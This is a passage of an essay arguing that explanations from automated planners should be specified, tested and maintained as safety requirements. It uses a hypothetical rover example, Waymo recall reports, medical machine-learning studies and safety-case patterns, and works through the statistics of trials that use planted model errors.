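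| Operators receive it within ten minutes of the plan | Yes, after ten minutes |
| No drive starts before somebody has reviewed its explanation | Yes, as soon as one does |
| Operators can know why the planner left out a photograph | No, this depends on other possible runs |

The rule about reviewing explanations resembles "first come, first served", one of Alpern and Schneider's examples of a safety property, where the bad thing is serving a later request before an earlier one. Software could enforce the rule by refusing to start a drive until it finds a record of the review. The rule should cover every drive, not only those the planner's model marks as hazardous, because the faulty rover model has no way to mark a drive with the arm out as hazardous. A reviewer could still satisfy the rule by clicking "reviewed" without reading anything.

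### Why one run is not enough

Suppose a scheduler like Perseverance's leaves out a photograph and the operators see only the finished schedule. The battery may have been too low, or another activity may have needed the camera. If the schedule looks the same in both cases, the operators can't tell which. Whether they know the reason in one run therefore depends on the system's other possible runs.

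Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use that word for requirements on a whole set of runs. One of their examples is a mean response time of at most one second across all runs. A single slow run doesn't break this requirement if enough of the others are fast. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, express explainability in the same way. Adapted to the photograph and slightly simplified, their requirement is

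□ (¬*photo* → ⋁*α* K(*α* ◇→ *photo*))

Here □ means "at all times", ⋁*α* means "for at least one change *α*", K means "the operator knows that", and ◇→ means "if this had been true, that might have followed". The formula means that whenever the photograph is missing from the schedule, the operator knows of some change, such as a fuller battery, that might have put it there.

In this logic, an operator knows something if it is true in every run that would have looked the same to the operator so far. If the display shows only the finished schedule, the operator cannot know that a fuller battery would have made a difference, because runs where the camera was busy look the same, and in those it would have made none. If the display also shows the battery level and the camera's bookings, the operator can tell the cases apart and the requirement holds.

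Finkbeiner and Siber describe two versions of a hiring system. Both produce the same runs, with the same applications and the same offers, but only one is explainable, because it lets applicants see afterwards what the recruiter was looking for. No property of single runs could distinguish the two versions, so explainability can't be a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense.

Software can check explainability requirements in small systems. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) presents a prototype that handles up to several thousand states, tested on classic games and an auction. Most planning models are far too large for it, since just twelve yes-or-no facts give 4,096 states.

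A successful check would also show only what an ideal observer "knows" after drawing every conclusion that the evidence allows. A tired operator may miss some of those conclusions. The checker uses a model of the system to work out what a fuller battery would have changed. If that model contains the same mistakes as the planner, a planner without the arm rule could pass as fully explainable.

### The engineering argument

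The case for making explanation a safety requirement doesn't depend on the formal definition. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A plan can be valid in the planner's model and still be dangerous.
2. Tests and formal checks miss some of the model errors behind such plans.
3. People can find some of the remaining errors only by comparing the planner's reasons with what experts know.
4. Explanations make that comparison possible.
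5. Engineers should therefore specify, test and maintain explanations, as they do other features that safety depends on.

### Valid plans that cause damage

The rover with its arm out is an invented example, but something similar happened in Phoenix, Arizona, on 21 May 2024. A driverless Waymo car with nobody inside was pulling over at low speed in an alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt, and the car suffered some damage. Waymo recalled the software in all 672 of its affected vehicles and described the fault to the US road safety regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). A collision could occur if four things were true together:

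- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface for driving.
- The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

The car had therefore detected the pole. The map showed open road around it, and the score presumably meant that hitting it would do little harm. A path through the pole was probably acceptable under both the map and the score, much as "drive, photograph" was valid in the rover's model. This is an inference, because Waymo left the cause field blank, but it fits the remedy. Waymo changed how the software responded to poles and added the missing hard edges to the map.

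A program that checked the path against Waymo's own map and damage scores would have accepted it, even though these are not a PDDL domain model and an engineer might call the missing edge bad input rather than a bad model. A later recall shows that correct detection isn't enough either. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping.

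These cases support only the premise that valid plans can be dangerous. Waymo's engineers began analyzing the pole fault after the crash, and nothing in the recall suggests that an explanation would have warned them earlier.

### What tests miss, and whether safeguards make up for it

Tests often share the assumptions of the model they test. On Earth Observing-1, for example, the simulator always supplied the voltage that a faulty rule required. Formal checks only compare a model with rules that someone has written down. A model can also go wrong when engineers change a neighboring part of the system.

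Waymo's cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, when Waymo released software on 20 August 2025 with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. With the new method, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car would then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this behaviour appeared only with the new release. Any tests Waymo ran before deploying the release broadly in mid-September didn't prevent it.

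A sceptic could still object that errors in the model do no harm if the safeguards are good. None of Waymo's cars hit anyone while passing a school bus, and Waymo reported that the sensors used to detect and avoid people were working throughout. Doctors and engineers have made a similar point about medical software. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a survey, stresses that a system can be reliable without being explainable and that the benefits of explainability "still need to be proven in practice".

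For many hazards this objection succeeds, as it does for traffic signals that reject conflicting greens.

But a safeguard also contains a rule, which can become outdated, as the rule about stowing Opportunity's arm did. Safeguards also have to measure danger independently. A collision alarm that ignored objects with low damage scores would not have protected the car from the pole.

Each hazard therefore has to be assessed separately to decide whether safeguards are enough. The case for making explanation a safety requirement is strongest where no independent safeguard covers the hazard, or where people sometimes have to override the safeguard that does.

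### A safe plan for the wrong reason

According to Waymo's account of the school bus fault, the software "reasoned that it should proceed" so that it would stop blocking the other vehicle. Any driving instructor would reject that reason, and if one had seen it during testing, Waymo might have found the fault before the release.

Waymo's engineers, however, found the error by noticing in October that cars were passing stopped school buses more often, and then investigating. They didn't need to know the reason to see the problem, because driving past an extended stop arm is visibly wrong. The case shows that an expert could recognise a bad reason, but not that knowing the reason was the only way to find the error.

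Reasons matter more when the behaviour looks right. Suppose the rover's faulty model still allows driving with the arm out, but now also covers heating. On a cold day, an arm that is out during a drive needs 3 units of energy to keep its motors warm. Stowing the arm costs 1 unit and the drive costs 4, as before:

| | Cold day | Warm day |
|---|---|---|
| Stow the arm, then drive | 1 + 4 = 5 units | 1 + 4 = 5 units |
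| Drive with the arm out | 4 + 3 = 7 units | 4 units |
| Plan with the lowest energy use | Stow first | Drive with the arm out |

A team that tests the planner with winter temperatures will see only safe plans. If an engineer asks why the rover stows its arm, the software plans again with stowing forbidden and reports that the alternative would use 2 more units. A real rover must not drive with its arm out, so the engineer expected to hear that no valid alternative exists. The engineer can therefore discover that the planner lacks this rule while every plan is still safe.

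Even here, a test at summer temperatures would also have exposed the fault, as would a model checker given the arm rule, so "only" is too strong. A more defensible premise is that comparing the planner's reasons with expert knowledge finds some errors that a particular set of tests and checks has missed. This premise still supports using explanations, but as one method among several. A team with a month to spare would have to consider whether spending it on more tests would find more errors.

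*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) compares explanations of a neural network's predictions with clinical knowledge. The researchers trained the network to predict whether an intensive care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour, then calculated how much each input influenced its predictions. The level of sedation had the most influence, followed by the share of oxygen in the air supplied and the ventilator's mode, while ethnicity, gender and age had almost none. This ranking agreed with a published checklist and clinicians' views, which gave the researchers more confidence in the network than its accuracy alone could. But the comparison found no error, so it doesn't show how reliably clinicians would notice one.

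### When the explanation repeats the mistake

The premise that explanations make the comparison possible faces more objections than the others. The most obvious is that an explanation drawn from a faulty model will contain the same fault. This helps a reviewer who knows the domain, as it helped the engineer in the cold-weather example. A reviewer without that knowledge would learn only that stowing the arm saves energy, and would have no reason to doubt it.

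For an expert to catch an error, the explanation also has to include the faulty part of the reasoning. Fox and colleagues warned in 2017 against answers that state the obvious, such as that an action "got me closer to the goal". That is true of almost any action in any model, faulty or not, so it gives an expert nothing to disagree with.

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, note that even explanations that closely match a system's behaviour can mislead. Several different explanations may match equally well, and small changes in the input may produce a different one. They are describing methods that approximate a neural network from outside. A planner with a written model avoids some of this, because software can change one rule and rerun the planner. But there can still be several true explanations to choose from. If a photograph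 is missing because the battery was low and the camera was busy, mentioning only the camera could hide a wrong battery figure.

A recall from 2026 shows how a good explanation could help identify the repair a system needs. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes such events to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first is a fault in the car's priorities and the second is a fault in its perception, so they call for different repairs, but someone watching the cars could not have told them apart. Waymo's remedy addressed both faults.

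### Reviewers who trust too much, or have no time

Explanations may also make reviewers less careful. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, warn that explanations which look more rigorous or complete than they are will encourage unjustified trust. People in the robot experiment followed the robot's advice against their own interest after reading a clear account of its designer's motives, which suggests that this can happen with planners.

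This objection could defeat the argument in a particular application. If reviewers approve more harmful plans with explanations than without them, the explanations make the system less safe and the team should withdraw them. Only a trial with the people who will review the plans can settle this.

A car that is pulling over can't wait for a person to read the reasons for its plan, and Perseverance makes new schedules while out of contact with Earth. But experts don't have to review the reasons at the moment of action. McDermid and colleagues distinguish explanations given before, during and after a decision, and Ward and Habli suggest that a self-driving vehicle may need to provide an explanation only after an incident. Engineers could review the reasons behind a sample of plans before each software release, then use recorded reasons to investigate anything odd that happens later.

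An explanation produced after an incident may still prevent the next one. The first known school bus event was on 22 September 2025. Waymo began installing the corrected software 44 days after that event and finished 56 days after it. In the meantime, its cars received 12 citations for passing school buses. A record of why the cars passed the buses might have shortened the diagnosis, as quicker answers about missing plans would have done on Deep Space 1. The recall doesn't show how much of the delay was spent on diagnosis rather than on writing and testing the repair.

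Requiring someone to review the explanation for each drive before it starts is suitable for a rover waiting for its daily commands, where a delay only wastes time. The same rule would be dangerous for a car or an aircraft, where waiting can itself cause an accident.

### Explanation software can fail too

If safety depends on explanations, it also depends on the software that produces them. That software may return nothing, describe an old version of the model, or give a reason that did not affect the plan. A critic could conclude that explanation merely adds another unreliable component.

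The conclusion that engineers should specify, test and maintain explanations is meant to deal with this. A specification can start from the elements that Finkbeiner and colleagues list: what the system must explain, how, when and to whom. For the rover, it might require that, before each new model goes into use, the software give an arm engineer the reason for the arm's position in every test drive and the best plan that leaves the arm in a different position.

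Some failures of explanation are easy to test for. A program can remove the rule that an explanation cites, run the planner again, and check that the plan changes as the explanation implies. It can also compare version numbers to check that the explanation came from the model in use. Jia and colleagues recommend generating explanations again whenever developers update a system, since the old ones describe the previous version. The same applies when the hardware changes.

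A missing explanation is less dangerous than a false one, provided the system can wait safely. If it can't, the team needs a procedure for accepting plans without an explanation. The explanation software has to meet a standard that depends on how much people rely on it. A display that operators glance at out of curiosity needs less testing than one an engineer uses to approve a model.

Requiring explanations can also reduce safety. Jia and colleagues chose a neural network and added explanations afterwards, rather than using a model that people can read directly, such as a decision tree. The network scored 0.923 and a decision tree 0.808 on a standard measure of how well a model separates patients who are ready from those who are not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A rule that only readable models are safe would have meant worse predictions for patients. Planning teams face a similar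 choice when a simpler domain model would be easier to explain but would leave out something that matters, such as heating.

### Published proposals for safety cases

A safety case is the usual place to argue that a requirement like this is justified and that the system meets it. Jia and colleagues define it as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in its context of use. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) explains that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, requires a safety case, and that UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, prescribes what it should contain. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with a main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom, but they can also write it as prose.

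Ward and Habli published a reusable pattern for the explanation branch of the tree. Its top claim is that a system is "sufficiently interpretable" for a stated use. Supporting that claim requires evidence that the explanation method is right and that the right people receive the explanations at the right time, in the right setting and in a format that suits them. They apply the pattern to a system for diagnosing eye disease, in which one neural network turns a scan into a map of the eye's tissues and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis. Neither network is readable in itself, but clinicians can inspect the map, which resembles a step in their own work.

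Jia and colleagues built part of a safety case for their ventilator system that uses explanations as evidence alongside accuracy figures. The ranking of inputs supports the claim that the predictions rest on valid clinical factors. They also calculated that at least five inputs would have to change for the network to reverse its prediction for one patient, which suggests that a small error in one measurement would not have reversed it. They mark this branch of the safety case as unfinished because one patient is not enough. They conclude that explanations have a valuable role but are "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety".

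*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a pattern for arguing from past failures. Developers list the failures they observed, test competing hypotheses about the cause, and show that their repair removes it. This pattern would suit the school bus fault. Waymo would have to show that the new predictions caused the behaviour and that the repair stopped it. Showing that the number of events fell would not be enough.

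These proposals were written for machine learning, but a planning team could use them with little change.

### One hazard, one claim

For the rover, the part of the safety case that relies on explanation might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The rover damages its arm by driving with it in the wrong position, because an arm rule in the domain model is missing, wrong or out of date |
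| Claim | Arm engineers find such errors before the rover uses a new version of the model |
| Argument | They see the planner's reasons for the arm's position in a range of drives and compare these with what they know about the hardware |
| Evidence | Tests that the explanations match the model, records of the reviews, and trials with planted errors |
| Requirement | Reviewers find at least 90% of planted arm errors and wrongly report a fault in at most 5% of sound models |

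Planted errors are rules that somebody deliberately removed or changed in a copy of the model without telling the reviewers. The percentages are illustrative. Jia and colleagues point out that there are no agreed formal measures of explanation quality, so a team would have to choose and defend its own.

The trial has to be large enough to support the claim. If reviewers found only 90% of errors, they would still have a 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, chance of finding all 29 planted errors. A perfect score on 29 errors therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the true detection rate is above 90%. If reviewers miss one, the team needs 46 planted errors in total to reach the same conclusion. This assumes that the results are independent, which is doubtful when the same three engineers review everything.

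The choice of errors for the trial matters as much as their number. They should be errors that have already passed the team's tests and formal checks, because reviewers are supposed to use the explanations to catch what those miss. Reviewers should also encounter the errors during ordinary work, because people who know they are in a trial will look harder than usual.

Some reviewers should work without the explanations, so that their results can be compared with those of reviewers who have them. Suppose one in 20 new versions of the model contains an arm error that has passed every test. If reviewers without explanations find 80% of these errors by reading the model and the plans, one version in 100 will reach the rover with an error. If reviewers with explanations find 90%, one in 200 will. Explanations could then be credited in the safety case with halving the remaining risk. If the two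 groups did equally well, the explanations would not belong in the safety case.

Software can guarantee compliance with the formal rule that no new model reaches the rover without a recorded review, while the trial measures whether the reviews are any good. Without the trial, a recorded review might show only that someone clicked a button.

The team can plant only the kinds of error that someone has already thought of, so the measured detection rate applies only to errors like those in the trial. Real faults from earlier missions, such as Earth Observing-1's voltage rule, would be better test cases than invented ones. The team should also record every real model error that reviewers missed and someone found later, and lower its estimate of the detection rate if there are more of these than the trial predicted.
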